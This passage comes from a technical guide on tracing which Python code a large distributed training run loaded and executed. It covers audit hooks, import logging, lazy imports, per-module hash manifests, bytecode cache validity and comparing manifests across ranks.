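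Dower and Heimes demonstrated a Linux handler that blocked Python files that failed a hash check. An administrator's script stored each file's SHA-256 hash in an extended attribute, which is metadata the file system keeps with the file. When Python opened the file, the handler hashed it again and refused to load it if the values differed. The demonstration failed immediately when the standard library files did not yet have stored hashes. Dower and Heimes also warned that container image layers can lose extended attributes, which is a serious problem for training jobs that start from an image. Keeping the expected hashes in a separate list would avoid this.

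### A hook that writes one line per event

The following hook works on Linux and writes one JSON line for each event it selects. The log directory must already exist.

```python
import hashlib, json, os, sys, time

fd = os.open(
    f"/var/log/pyaudit/{os.uname().nodename}-{os.getpid()}.jsonl",
    os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT | os.O_APPEND, 0o600)

def sha(data):
    if isinstance(data, str):
        data = data.encode("utf-8", "surrogatepass")
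    if isinstance(data, (bytes, bytearray, memoryview)):
        return hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()

FIELDS = {
    "cpython.run_file": lambda a: {"file": a[0]},
    "import": lambda a: {"module": a[0], "path": a[1], "search": a[2]},
    "open": lambda a: {"file": a[0], "mode": a[1]},
    "compile": lambda a: {"file": a[1], "sha256": sha(a[0])},
    "marshal.loads": lambda a: {"sha256": sha(a[0])},
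    "exec": lambda a: {"file": a[0].co_filename, "name": a[0].co_name},
    "pickle.find_class": lambda a: {"module": a[0], "name": a[1]},
    "ctypes.dlopen": lambda a: {"library": a[0]},
    "subprocess.Popen": lambda a: {"args": a[1]},
    "os.system": lambda a: {"command": a[0]},
}

def hook(event, args):
    pick = FIELDS.get(event)
    if pick:
        row = {"time": time.time(), "pid": os.getpid(),
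               "ppid": os.getppid(), "event": event}
        row.update(pick(args))
        os.write(fd, (json.dumps(row, default=repr) + "\n").encode())

sys.addaudithook(hook)
```

The hook opens its log file before it is attached and writes with `os.write`, which raises no event. If it called `open()` for each line, it would trigger itself endlessly. The hook doesn't catch its own errors, so a full disk would make the next import fail and probably end the run. A lab can prevent this by wrapping the last lines in a `try` block, but the log may then have gaps.

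A hook records only events that happen after it is added. If `train.py` adds the hook on its first line, the log misses the reading and compiling of `train.py` and everything that loads at start-up. A better place to add it is a file called `sitecustomize.py` in the image's `site-packages`, because Python imports that file automatically before it runs the launch script. The log then includes the launch script, but its `compile` event has no source text, so a hook has to read the file itself to compute a digest. Code in `.pth` files still runs before the hook is added, so the log omits it.

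To also receive the start-up events, a lab has to add a C hook before Python initialises. In practice, it replaces the `python` program in the image with its own small program, which adds the hook and then starts the interpreter as usual. Dower and Heimes describe C hooks as faster and harder to bypass, but say their drawback is that they need a custom Python.

In the invented run, `sitecustomize.py` can easily fail to install the hook. If a colleague keeps a file of that name in `/shared/tools`, Python imports hers instead, because `PYTHONPATH` comes before `site-packages`. If the researcher launches the job with an interpreter from her own environment on shared storage, that environment doesn't contain the file. If the log directory is missing, Python prints an error and continues without the hook. None of these failures stops the run, so somebody should count the logs and find out why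 any rank has none.

### Child processes and data-loading workers

A hook receives events only from its own process. Each rank is a separate interpreter, so `sitecustomize.py` runs in each one. Each rank then commonly starts several workers to read and prepare data, and `collate` normally runs in these workers. With eight workers per rank, the invented run has 8,192 of them. Whether a worker has a hook depends on how Python starts it.

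With the `fork` method, the parent process raises an `os.fork` event, and the operating system copies the process. The worker gets the parent's hooks, whether written in C or Python, and the modules the parent already loaded. If the rank imported `collate` before starting its workers, they use it without importing it again, so it may not appear in their logs. A reviewer has to combine each worker's log with its parent's, which is why the sample hook records the parent's process number.

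The `spawn` method starts a new interpreter for each worker. A hook in `sitecustomize.py` is active from the beginning. If `train.py` adds the hook under the usual `if __name__ == "__main__":` line, the call never runs in a worker, because Python re-imports the script there under the name `__mp_main__`. If `train.py` adds it outside that block, the hook misses any events before the call runs.

With `forkserver`, the rank starts one fresh interpreter as a server, which forks a worker each time the rank requests one. The workers inherit the server's hooks, not the rank's. Python 3.14 made `forkserver` the default on Linux, replacing `fork`. A lab that adds its hook in `train.py` could therefore lose the workers' records just by upgrading Python, unless its training framework sets the start method itself.

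The start method also affects which code runs. By default, PyTorch's data loader starts new workers for every pass through the data. With `fork`, they get the copy of `collate` in the rank's memory. With `spawn`, they import it from disk again, and with `forkserver` they do so unless the server has already loaded it. If a colleague edits `/shared/tools/collate.py` on the third day, workers that import it afterwards use the new version, and the batches change. A snapshot from the start of the run would not show the edit, but hooks in the workers would record a new digest.

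Programs that aren't Python, such as compilers and shell scripts, have no audit hooks, so the parent's `subprocess.Popen` event records the command and its arguments but not what the program does next. Python's `multiprocessing` module starts its interpreters through the lower-level `_posixsubprocess`, which raised no event until a later change. CPython's *Commit graph* lists that change and another, from June 2025, that added an event for `sys.remote_exec`. This function runs a script inside another Python process that is already running, so a training job can now receive code from outside without importing it.

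### What the hooks cost

Dower ran the Python Performance Benchmark Suite with the audit events added but no hook attached. The vast majority of the benchmarks ran between 1.05 times faster and 1.05 times slower than before, which is consistent with measurement noise. He deliberately left out the slowdown with hooks attached, because whoever adds a hook has chosen to trade speed for information. His figures therefore don't show how much a hook would slow a lab's training runs. Dower and Heimes call Python hooks slow but give no numbers.

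A rough calculation suggests that the hook adds little to start-up time. If each rank loads 3,000 modules from cached bytecode, and each module raises an `import`, `open`, `marshal.loads` and `exec` event, the hook writes 12,000 lines. At 20 microseconds a line, that takes about a quarter of a second. Across 1,024 ranks, the logs total some 12 million lines, so the lab may care more about storage than time.

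The hook's overhead is harder to predict in the training loop. Ordinary function calls raise no events, and most of a training step runs in compiled code. However, Python raises an event each time a program calls the built-in function `id()`, which training frameworks use to look up parameters. A hook written in Python runs for every one of these events, even if it ignores them. It holds the interpreter's global lock while it runs, so other Python threads in the process wait. A hook written in C can discard unwanted events much faster. Timing a thousand steps with and without the hook would show how much it slows a particular job.

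Data loading can add more overhead. If the workers read ten million small image files through Python's `open`, the sample hook writes ten million lines in each pass through the data. Logging only files that end in `.py`, `.pyc` or `.so` avoids this. Dower and Heimes advise against filtering logs early, but their concern is intruders, who could read any file. For a record of code, the filter loses little, since Python still raises a `compile` event if a job reads text from an oddly named file and runs it.

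### The five pieces of code in the audit log

With the sample hook in the image's `sitecustomize.py`, each rank of the invented run would leave the following.

| | Events | What the reviewer learns | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `fastopt`, in the image | `open` under `site-packages`, `marshal.loads`, `exec` | The rank loaded the image's copy | Which of its functions ran |
| B: edited `loss.py` | `open` in the checkout, `compile`, `exec` | The digest of the edited text | The text itself |
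| C: stray `collate.py` | `import` with the search path, `open` in `/shared/tools`, `compile`, `exec` | The file's location and digest, and why Python chose it | The text itself |
| D: `kernels.so` | `subprocess.Popen`, then two `import` events | The compiler command and the library's path | The library's digest, and any libraries it loaded |
| E: call during checkpoint loading | `open`, `pickle.find_class`, perhaps `os.system` | The checkpoint's path and the function's name | The checkpoint's digest |

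A lab could store the source text of the edited loss function and the stray `collate.py` along with their digests, since the `compile` event includes it. The reviewer would then have the exact source that ran, which none of the trackers can guarantee. This would also copy any passwords in those files into the log, as a tracker's snapshot does.

The digests don't always match between ranks that ran the same code. If rank 900 loads the bytecode that rank 0 cached, rank 0's log has a digest of the source text and rank 900's has a digest of the bytecode. A lab can avoid this by setting the environment variable `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX` to a separate empty directory for each process, but every rank then starts more slowly because it has to compile from source.

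For `kernels.so`, the compiler command helps a lot because it contains the compiler's options. It appears in the log only if Python runs the compiler directly. Many projects call a build tool such as Ninja, which runs the compiler itself, so the log contains only the call to Ninja. The hook could easily hash the library when it receives the second `import` event, but this would mean reading the file twice.

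The hooks add the most when a run loads a checkpoint. If the checkpoint's instructions run a shell command, the `os.system` event contains the whole command. If they call a function that raises no events, the hooks would record only its name, not its arguments. Ordinary checkpoints also look up functions, mostly ones that rebuild tensors, and so do workers started with `spawn`, which receive their instructions as a pickle. The reviewer would have to find one unusual name among many routine ones, which would be quick with a list of the names that the lab's normal checkpoints use.

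## How else can imports be logged, and what do lazy imports change?

An audit hook gives a fuller account of a process's imports than any other method inside Python, but someone has to write it and add it to the image. Other methods are quicker to set up. Some log each import as it happens, and others produce a single list before or after the run.

### Logging imports as they happen

The interpreter's `-v` option prints messages to the error output as Python loads each module. The messages include the path of the file that supplied the code, which is the `.pyc` file if Python used cached bytecode. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONVERBOSE` does the same and also affects child interpreters. The output includes modules that `.pth` files import, which a hook in `sitecustomize.py` misses. However, Python prints three lines for each module it loads from cached bytecode, so a job with 1,024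 ranks that each load 3,000 modules would print over nine million lines into the same stream as its warnings.

The `-X importtime` option prints each module's name and loading time, and people use it to find slow imports. It doesn't print paths, so the stray `collate.py` would look just like the image's `collate`. Lines can also get mixed up when several threads import at once. The timing code is in the C function behind the `import` statement, so the output omits a module loaded with `importlib.import_module` but lists whatever that module imports.

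By default, `-X importtime` shows only the first import of each module. A developer argued in *-X importtrace to supplement -X importtime for loaded modules* that people untangling a large codebase need to see every path to a slow dependency. Since Python 3.14, `-X importtime=2` adds a line for each import of an already loaded module.

A program can also add a logging finder to `sys.meta_path`, the list of finders that Python tries when a module isn't in `sys.modules`. According to Python's *sys* documentation, Python calls each finder's `find_spec()` method with at least the module's full name. The logging finder records the name and returns `None`, so Python moves on to the next finder. To log the module's path too, the logging finder has to call the standard finder itself and read the location from the result. The logging finder must come first in the list, because Python stops at the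 first finder that locates the module.

Python doesn't call finders when a program imports a module that is already loaded. In *Hook for imports of already loaded modules*, a user who wanted a graph of which modules import which found that if A and C both import B, Python calls a finder only for the first import. Another user recommended replacing `builtins.__import__`, the function that every `import` statement calls, with a wrapper that logs the call and then runs the original. The wrapper also receives the importing module's global variables, so it can log which module imported B. It misses imports made with `importlib.import_module`, which doesn't call `__import__`.

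scooby, a package that reports which software versions a Python session uses, contains such a wrapper, and MLflow infers a model's packages in a similar way. In Debian's *tracker.py*, a copy of scooby's source, the wrapper saves only the part of a module's name before the first dot. It skips relative imports, names that start with an underscore, the standard library and four other packages. For the invented run it would list `collate` without showing that the file came from `/shared/tools`. It would omit a stray `random.py` altogether, because the standard library has a module of that name. This is fine for a bug report, but it is weak evidence of which code ran.

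### Lists made before or after the run

A job can use an exit handler to save the contents of `sys.modules`. Most entries have a `__file__` attribute with a path, and modules loaded through `importlib.import_module` are included too. Python's documentation advises copying `sys.modules` before looping over it, because another thread may import something during the loop. The larger problem is that Python doesn't run exit handlers if the scheduler kills the process, which is how many training jobs end. Data-loading workers started with `fork` don't run the rank's exit handlers either.

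The standard library's `modulefinder` lists a script's imports without running the job. It compiles the launch script, looks for import instructions, finds each module on the search path and does the same for those modules. The list includes imports that may never happen, such as the fallback in a `try` statement, and misses modules whose names the program reads from a configuration file. If a reviewer runs it in a shell without `PYTHONPATH=/shared/tools`, it will find the image's `collate`, which no rank ran.

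| | What triggers an entry | Path | `importlib.import_module` | Module already loaded | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-v` | Python loads a module | Yes | Yes | No | Floods the job's error output |
| `-X importtime` | An `import` statement loads a module | No | No | Only with `importtime=2` | Mixes up lines from different threads |
| Finder first in `sys.meta_path` | Python searches for a module | Only if it calls the standard finder | Yes | No | Misses files that a program loads directly by path |
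| Wrapper around `__import__` | An `import` statement runs | Only if it looks up the loaded module | No | Yes | Misses everything before the program installs it |
| `sys.modules` at exit | The process exits normally | Usually | Yes | Yes, once per module | Leaves nothing if the process is killed |
| `modulefinder` | An `import` statement is in the code, whether or not it runs | Yes, as found during the scan | No | Lists each module once | Includes modules that never load |

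### How a lazy import works

A lazy import puts off loading a module until the program first uses the imported name. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025) proposed the syntax `lazy import evals` to make programs start faster. Python's developers accepted it for version 3.15, which the release notes date to 9 October 2026 (Python, 2026). Galindo Salgado and colleagues report that lazy imports cut start-up time by 50 to 70 per cent for command-line tools, and that organisations with large codebases have also used them to shorten the initialisation of machine-learning training.

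When Python reaches `lazy import evals`, it calls `__lazy_import__` instead of `__import__`. This function adds the module's name to `sys.lazy_modules` and returns a proxy, a placeholder object of type `types.LazyImportType`. Python assigns the proxy to `evals` without looking for a file, so a misspelt module name causes no error yet.

Python does the real import when the program first uses `evals`. It calls `__import__`, loads the module and replaces the proxy with it. The search uses `sys.path` and the finders as they are then, not as they were when Python reached the `lazy` line. If the import fails, the proxy stays in place and Python tries again at the next use. After `lazy from loss import cross_entropy`, the first use of `cross_entropy` loads all of `loss.py`, because Python can't run part of a file.

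With lazy imports, audit hooks, finders and `__import__` wrappers still work, but their entries appear at first use. JetBrains' *Explicit Lazy Imports Are Coming to Python 3.15* (2026) shows this with a script that imports pandas, matplotlib and numpy but never uses pandas. With ordinary imports, pandas took half of the import time. With lazy imports, it did not appear in the `-X importtime` output, and numpy moved from `sys.lazy_modules` to `sys.modules` once the script used it. This partly helps reviewers, because the list of loaded modules includes fewer that the run never needed.

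Lazy imports can also change what a run computes. Research code often has modules that, when imported, register a model in a table or replace a function in another module. If such an import becomes lazy and nothing uses the imported name, the registration or replacement never happens. Two runs with identical files but different lazy-import settings can therefore train with different loss functions, so the log should include those settings.

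### Making imports lazy or eager

By default, Python makes an import lazy if the statement includes the `lazy` keyword or the module appears in the importing file's `__lazy_modules__` list. Setting `PYTHON_LAZY_IMPORTS=all`, passing `-X lazy_imports=all` or calling `sys.set_lazy_imports("all")` makes ordinary module-level imports lazy too. Imports inside functions and `try` blocks, star imports and calls to `importlib.import_module` stay eager, so Python loads those modules immediately.

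Galindo Salgado and colleagues also specified a `none` setting that would make every import eager, but the developers dropped it before release. *Concerns about `-X lazy_imports=none`* discusses how converting the standard library's own deferred imports to the new syntax would break much of the library under that setting. Many of those imports are deferred because two modules import each other, and loading both at once causes an error. Schreiner and Smith have since converted one such module in *use lazy imports for concurrent.futures*, noting that lazy imports "cannot be disabled".

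A program can still supply a filter function that decides whether each import may be lazy, and `sys.set_lazy_imports_filter(lambda *args: False)` makes them all eager. Python calls the filter when it reaches the import statement, so the program has to set it before the imports in question. Making every import eager this way would probably cause the same circular-import errors. A lab could write a filter that allows lazy imports only in standard library modules, then test whether its other packages still load.

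### A module that first loads at step 10,000

Suppose the example run uses Python 3.15 and `train.py` contains `lazy import evals`. Every 10,000 steps, rank 0 calls `evals.run(model)` to measure the model on held-out data, and the job keeps the checkpoint with the best score. Just before step 0, each rank saves its list of loaded modules. The list doesn't include `evals`, because no rank has used it yet.

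At ten seconds a step, the first evaluation comes almost 28 hours later. By then the researcher has edited `evals.py` for her next experiment. Rank 0 now searches for the module, finds the edited file and runs it, along with any modules it imports. The edit affects which checkpoint the lab keeps. A reviewer with only the step-0 list would not know that `evals` was part of the run. An audit hook still logging would record the new file's digest and the time it loaded.

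The step-0 list would have the same gap in older versions if `train.py` imported `evals` inside a function. Galindo Salgado and colleagues found that about 17 per cent of imports in the standard library, excluding its tests, were already inside functions or methods to defer them. Part of `concurrent.futures` may likewise load only when a checkpoint routine first uses a thread pool while saving a file.

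If a rank lazily imports a module that only its data-loading workers use, the rank never replaces the proxy with the real module. Each worker it forks inherits the proxy and imports the module from disk at first use, so new workers can pick up an edit made during the run, even with `fork`.

A list taken at step 0 should therefore include the imports still pending. `sys.lazy_modules` isn't a reliable source for these. Petr showed in *Sys.lazy_modules clarification* that it can contain names that aren't modules, such as `math.pi`, and names of modules that Python has already loaded. The following function for Python 3.15 looks for the proxies instead.

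```python
import sys, types

def import_state():
    loaded, pending = {}, []
    for name, module in sys.modules.copy().items():
        loaded[name] = None
        if issubclass(type(module), types.ModuleType):
            space = dict(object.__getattribute__(module, "__dict__"))
            loaded[name] = space.get("__file__")
            pending += [f"{name}: {value!r}" for value in space.values()
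                        if type(value) is types.LazyImportType]
    return loaded, pending
```

It reads each module's namespace directly because `importlib` has an older lazy-loading class, `LazyLoader`, whose modules appear in `sys.modules` before their code runs. Reading `__file__` from one of these modules in the usual way would load it and so change the list being made.

### How pip plans to stop late imports

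pip, Python's package installer, normally runs from the same environment into which it installs packages. If it imports one of its own modules after unpacking a package, the package may have overwritten that module, and the attacker's code runs during installation. Coopersmith (2026), in *pip self-update functionality can import newly installed modules after wheel installation*, passed on a security advisory about such a case. pip checked for a newer version of itself after installing packages, and the fix moved the check to before installation.

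Lazy imports give pip more chances to load a module after installation has started. One participant in the discussion of the `none` setting suggested that pip add an audit hook that raises an exception on any `import` event from that point. Pip could keep using modules it had already loaded, because they raise no event. A participant working on pip agreed, but wanted the hook to also cover standard library names, because a malicious package can contain a module with one of those names. Another suggested emptying `sys.path`, but pip would still find its own submodules in its package directory, where the new package may have replaced them.

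Someone objected that malicious code can trivially bypass a hook written in Python. The proposer replied that an attacker would already need to be running code to do that, which is what the hook exists to prevent. This reply is convincing for pip, which runs only trusted code until it unpacks the package, but much less so for a training job, which has run all of the researcher's start-up code by step 0.

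pip has to load its pending lazy imports before it blocks new ones, or it will crash itself. For that reason a pip maintainer opposed a proposal to delete `sys.lazy_modules`, in the thread *Remove sys.lazy_modules?*. He measured about 0.01 milliseconds to load pending imports with its help, against about 10 milliseconds to search every module's namespace, or 0.8 after optimisation. The proposer agreed to keep it. A delay of 10 milliseconds matters to pip, which people run billions of times a month, but not to a training run that lasts weeks. The maintainer expects the next version of pip to crash if anything triggers an import after installation starts.

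A lab could borrow the idea by running one short evaluation and writing one throwaway checkpoint before step 0, so that most late modules load early. It could then investigate any further import. Raising an exception instead, as pip plans to, could end a 1,024-GPU run because a plotting helper loaded late.

### When to open and close the log

The log should start before any of the job's own code runs. Python 3.15 adds `.start` files, which name functions for Python to call at start-up, and deprecates the `import` lines in `.pth` files that could run arbitrary code. This makes start-up code a little easier to inspect, because a reviewer can read the `.start` files to see which functions ran before `train.py`.

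The log should stay open until the process exits, and the recorder should write each entry immediately, since a killed process can't write anything at the end.

It also helps to save the output of `import_state()` before step 0 and with every checkpoint. The list saved with a checkpoint shows what the process had loaded by then, and anything loaded later can't have affected those weights. If a job crashes and resumes, the new processes import everything again, possibly from edited files. So finding out which code produced the final checkpoint requires the logs of every process that contributed to it, including those from before the crash.

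## How is loaded code hashed, and what does a hash show?

An import log gives the path of each module a process loaded, but the file at that path can change. The researcher in the invented run might edit `loss.py` ten times in a week. A manifest lists each loaded module with its path and a digest of its file. Hashing the whole list produces a single digest, so 1,024 ranks can check whether their lists match by exchanging 32 bytes each.

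### Building a manifest

A process can build its own manifest in five steps:

1. Copy `sys.modules`.
2. Read each module's spec, a small object in which Python stores how it found the module. The spec's `origin` is the path of the source file or extension, and `cached` is the path where Python keeps the module's bytecode.
3. Hash both files with SHA-256.
4. Read `/proc/self/maps`, where Linux lists the files mapped into the process's memory, and hash every file mapped as executable code.
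5. Sort the entries, write them out as text and hash the text.

The following code does this on Linux with Python 3.11 or later.

```python
import hashlib, json, sys, types

def sha(path):
    try:
        with open(path, "rb") as f:
            return hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
    except (OSError, TypeError):
        return None

def manifest():
    rows = {}
    for name, module in sys.modules.copy().items():
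        space = {}
        if issubclass(type(module), types.ModuleType):
            space = object.__getattribute__(module, "__dict__")
        spec = space.get("__spec__")
        origin = spec.origin if spec else space.get("__file__")
        cached = spec.cached if spec else None
        rows["module " + name] = [origin, sha(origin), sha(cached)]
    with open("/proc/self/maps") as maps:
        lines = maps.readlines()
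    for line in lines:
        part = line.rstrip("\n").split(maxsplit=5)
        if len(part) == 6 and "x" in part[1] and part[5][0] == "/":
            rows["library " + part[5]] = [sha(part[5])]
    text = json.dumps(rows, sort_keys=True, indent=0)
    return text, hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The code takes the path from the spec because a module's `__file__` can be misleading. Since Python 3.11, the interpreter has contained bytecode for the modules it needs at start-up, such as `os`. `os.__file__` still gives the path of an `os.py` that the process normally never read, while the spec's origin is `frozen`. The code finds the interpreter's own file through `/proc/self/maps`, and that file's digest covers these modules.

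If a job starts with `python train.py`, the launch script has no spec, so the code uses `__file__` and leaves the bytecode digest empty. This is correct because Python never reads cached bytecode for a script it runs directly, as a user worked out in *Rules on bytecode generation*.

The shared libraries matter because much of a training framework isn't Python. PyTorch's compiled core, `torch._C`, is a single entry in `sys.modules`. A profile in the PyTorch developers' forum post *Delving into what happens when you `import torch`* shows that most of the time spent importing `torch._C` goes to C++ code that registers PyTorch's operations as the libraries load. A stray library that registered its own version of an operation could change the training even if every Python file stayed the same. The host machine usually mounts the GPU driver's libraries into the container, so the image digest doesn't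 cover them, but the manifest does.

The libraries in a GPU build of PyTorch total several gigabytes and take a few seconds to hash. The Python files take much less time, and opening them adds little to the file traffic of an ordinary start-up. ALCF's *Environment Path Analysis*, from a US supercomputing centre, counts file-system events while four ranks start PyTorch. It recorded about 5.7 million events on the software environment's root and its parent directories, and another 377,000 on PyTorch's own Python files. Building a manifest of 3,000 modules opens about 6,000 files per rank.

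A digest can confirm that a file matches the one a run loaded, but nobody can recover the file's text from it, so a lab should also save each file the first time any run reports its digest. After the first run, only new or edited files take up additional space.

### A digest of code that never ran

The code above reads each file when the job calls `manifest()`, not when Python imports the module, so a manifest can be wrong in the same way as a tracker's snapshot. If the researcher saves an edit to `loss.py` after the import but before the call, the manifest contains the digest of the edited file, which the rank never ran.

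Comparing file hashes across ranks doesn't reveal that the ranks imported different code if they all hash the file after it was edited. For example, if rank 3 imported the old version and rank 900 imported the new one, but both hash the file after the edit, their digests match.

The file behind a path can also change without an edit. Teams often point a symbolic link such as `/shared/tools/current` to the latest release, and someone may redirect it while a job is starting. Network file systems commonly let each machine cache information about a file for some seconds, so two machines that read the same path at the same moment can receive different bytes.

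Changing a compiled library's file after the library is loaded can affect the running process. Python keeps a copy of the code it has loaded, but the operating system reads a mapped library from its file piece by piece, as the process needs it. If a build tool writes a new library and renames it over the old one, running processes keep using the old file. Linux then adds `(deleted)` to the old file's path in `/proc/self/maps`, and the code above records an empty digest because it finds no file at that path. If someone instead copies a new version into the existing file with `cp`, the processes may run a mixture of old and new code, or crash.

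A quick check of each file's change time finds most late changes. Linux updates this time whenever the file's contents or metadata change, and ordinary users can't set it back. If it is later than when the process started, the manifest should mark the digest as doubtful. The check gives some false alarms, for instance when only permissions change, and it can't recover the earlier text.

### Hashing the bytes that Python reads

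A job can avoid the gap between import and hashing by hashing the same bytes that Python then executes. In Chromium's copy of the import code, the standard source and bytecode loaders read every file through one method, `get_data`, so wrapping that method is enough to hash the files.

```python
import hashlib
from importlib import _bootstrap_external as ext

read, seen = ext.FileLoader.get_data, []

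def get_data(self, path):
    data = read(self, path)
    seen.append((self.name, path, hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()))
    return data

ext.FileLoader.get_data = get_data
```

If a lab puts this wrapper in the image's `sitecustomize.py`, it covers modules that load after that point, including those that exist only as bytecode. The wrapper relies on a private part of Python's import code, so a Python upgrade could break it. The open-code hook can start earlier, but a lab has to write it in C. The hook gives the same digests, except that Python versions without the fix for CVE-2026-2297 don't call it for modules that exist only as bytecode.

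Like the open-code hook, the wrapper misses the contents of compiled extensions.

### Hashing the code in memory

A process can also go through the functions a module currently holds and hash each one's code object, which contains its bytecode, constants and the names it uses. If another module has run `loss.cross_entropy = my_version`, the digest for `loss` changes, but every digest of the file `loss.py` stays the same.

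The module's top-level code is missing, though. The loader executes that code object and keeps no reference to it, so by step 0 only the functions and classes it created are left. A function's code object also doesn't contain outside values that affect the function, such as a global variable for the loss scale.

These digests are also hard to compare. *PEP 552* (Peterson, 2017), a proposal about cached bytecode, mentions that compiling the same source twice can give different bytes for reasons it doesn't address. One reason is that Python's `marshal` module, which converts code objects to bytes, writes some objects differently depending on how many references to them exist at the time. A lab can avoid this by hashing the fields of the code object separately, but a reviewer still has to compile each candidate source file with the same Python version to find a match. Hashing code in memory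 is therefore more useful for finding replaced functions than for recording which files a run used.

### Storing files under their digest

The launcher can instead prevent the files from changing. It copies the checkout and `/shared/tools` into write-once storage, in a directory named after the digest of its contents, and starts the job from there. The next launch after an edit creates a new directory, while running jobs keep reading the old one. The path in an import log then includes the digest, and a reviewer can still read the code later.

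The storage server has to enforce read-only access, because the researcher who owns the files can change their permission bits back. The launcher also needs a list of the directories to copy, and it can't copy `kernels.so`, which doesn't exist yet.

| | What the digest describes | Compiled libraries | Replaced functions | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hashed after import | The file at the time of hashing | Yes, if unchanged since loading | No | A function call before step 0 |
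| Bytes hashed as Python reads them | Exactly what Python received | No | No | A wrapper or hook in place before the imports |
| Code objects hashed in memory | The functions held at that moment | No | Yes | Matching Python versions |
| Files stored under their digest | Files that cannot change | Yes, if copied before launch | No | A copying step and protected storage |

For most labs, storing files under their digest is the best first step because it keeps the text as well as the hash and adds only seconds to each launch. The `get_data` wrapper then catches whatever the launcher didn't copy.

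### When bytecode and source disagree

A manifest needs digests of both the source and the cached bytecode because Python may run bytecode that doesn't come from the current source. Peterson's proposal, which took effect in Python 3.7, defines how Python checks whether a cached `.pyc` file is still valid. The first four bytes of the file's 16-byte header identify the bytecode version, the next four hold settings, and the last eight hold either the source's modification time and size or a 64-bit hash of the source.

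| Mode | What Python compares at import | When old bytecode still runs |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, the default | Modification time in whole seconds, and size | The source changed but both values are the same |
| Checked hash | A hash of the whole source file | Two versions of the source have the same 64-bit hash |
| Unchecked hash | Nothing | After any edit to the source |

Timestamps remained the default because reading and hashing every source file takes longer than looking up its time and size. Unchecked mode is for systems in which something else, such as a Linux distribution's package manager, keeps the bytecode current. The proposal *“`__pysource__`” file layout for installed modules* points out that Python then silently ignores edits to the source, which may confuse people unfamiliar with the mode. Starting Python with `--check-hash-based-pycs always` makes it check this bytecode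 too, but has no effect on bytecode files that use timestamps.

An image build can set the mode without anyone choosing it. According to Python's *py_compile*, the standard library's compiler uses checked hashes if `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is set. Build tools set this variable to a fixed date so that repeated builds give identical files. The variable doesn't affect the bytecode that Python writes during an ordinary import, so the packages in an image can have hashes while the files in the researcher's checkout have timestamps.

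Another option Peterson lists for distributors is to give every source file a fixed timestamp. If someone later edits a file and gives it the same timestamp again, Python's check of timestamp and size can detect the edit only if the size changed. Changing a learning rate from `0.1` to `0.2` leaves the size the same, so if the old bytecode is still there, Python trains with `0.1`.

The bug Bayer reported, in which Python keeps stale bytecode after two edits within a second, has the same cause. Two core developers accepted in principle a fix that would stop Python from caching bytecode for a file modified during the current second. The patch's test still needed work when the issue last changed, in June 2021. Chromium's copy of the loader doesn't contain the fix.

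None of the modes protects against tampering. The hash in the header is computed from the source and does not cover the bytecode that follows, so anyone who can write to the directory can put other bytecode under a valid header. Peterson states in his proposal that security is not a concern for this hash, and he uses a fast one with a fixed key. A manifest should therefore contain a SHA-256 digest of the whole `.pyc` file.

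A reviewer who has both files can check whether they match. The first line below skips the header and rebuilds the code object without running it. The comparison then gives `True` if the source compiles to the same code.

```python
cached = marshal.loads(pyc_bytes[16:])
cached == compile(source_bytes, path, "exec", dont_inherit=True)
```

She has to use the run's Python version and optimisation level. If the `.pyc` may come from an attacker, she should do this on an isolated machine, because `marshal` can crash on malformed data.

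Checked hashes also make ranks easier to compare, because every rank reads both the source and the cached bytecode. Otherwise, one rank may read the source while the others read its cached bytecode, which gives them different digests. If the launcher runs `python -m compileall --invalidation-mode checked-hash` on the copied code before the job starts, ranks that ran the same modules get the same digests from the `get_data` wrapper. However, each rank then has to read all its source files, perhaps 60 MB for 3,000 modules.

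### Code that no file hash covers

Some of the code a training run executes is never in a file that Python imports, or doesn't exist until after the manifest is complete.

A program can build a function as text and pass it to `exec`. The text may depend on a configuration value or on data, so the digest of the file that builds it may not identify the code that ran. A complete record therefore needs audit hooks too, as Dower says.

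**Functions replaced in memory.** If a loaded file contains code that replaces a function, the manifest includes that file but may not show whether the replacement happened. For example, if a module replaces the loss function only when the environment variable `FAST_LOSS` is set, runs with and without it have identical manifests. Settings, command-line arguments and environment variables therefore belong in the record too.

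Standard pickle stores only a function's name, so the code is loaded from a local file, which can be hashed. The library cloudpickle, which several tools use to send work to other machines, can store the function's bytecode, and does so for functions defined in the launch script or a notebook. A rank that receives its training function this way runs code that isn't in any file on its machine. Hashing the pickled bytes before loading them covers this case, and audit hooks can record the `code.__new__` and `function.__new__` events that Python raises when the function is rebuilt.

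During training, `torch.compile` generates source code on the GPU host for new kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU. It compiles the code and passes the result to the GPU driver as data, and the driver may translate it again. The kernels depend on the compiler's version and the GPU model, and some may come from a cache that an earlier run filled. If a lab gives each run an empty cache directory and saves it afterwards, the reviewer has the files that `torch.compile` generated and knows that this run made them.

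### Comparing 1,024 ranks

A manifest entry with a module name, a path and one digest takes roughly 150 bytes. If a job loads 3,000 modules, for example, each manifest is about 450 KB, and 1,024 manifests take about 461 MB. The code above writes a second digest for most modules, which brings the total closer to 680 MB. `len(sys.modules)` gives the actual number of modules for a particular job.

Most of this is repeated across ranks. Each rank can send rank 0 the 32-byte digest of its manifest, and rank 0 can group the ranks with equal digests. If all the digests match, the run needs to save only one manifest and 32 KB of digests. Otherwise, one rank from each group saves its full manifest, and a text comparison shows which entries differ. Eight data-loading workers per rank would add 8,192 digests, for a total of 295 KB. Workers often load fewer modules than their rank, so a lab should compare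 workers with other workers.

Some differences between ranks are harmless. For example, if only rank 0 imports the experiment tracker, its manifest will never match the rest. In the invented run, each machine compiles its own `kernels.so`, which could split the ranks into 128 groups of eight and hide every other difference. Computing separate digests for Python modules and libraries helps, as does compiling the extension once and copying it to all machines.

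Once a lab has dealt with these, any rank that differs needs an explanation. Suppose the `get_data` wrapper reports one digest for `loss.py` on 1,023 ranks and another on rank 900. The researcher can tell that at least one version is not what she meant to train with, even if she doesn't know which is right. She would be unlikely to notice otherwise, because the run doesn't crash and the loss curve looks normal. In the simplest kind of parallel training, the ranks average their gradients, so rank 900 contributes only 1/1,024 of each update.

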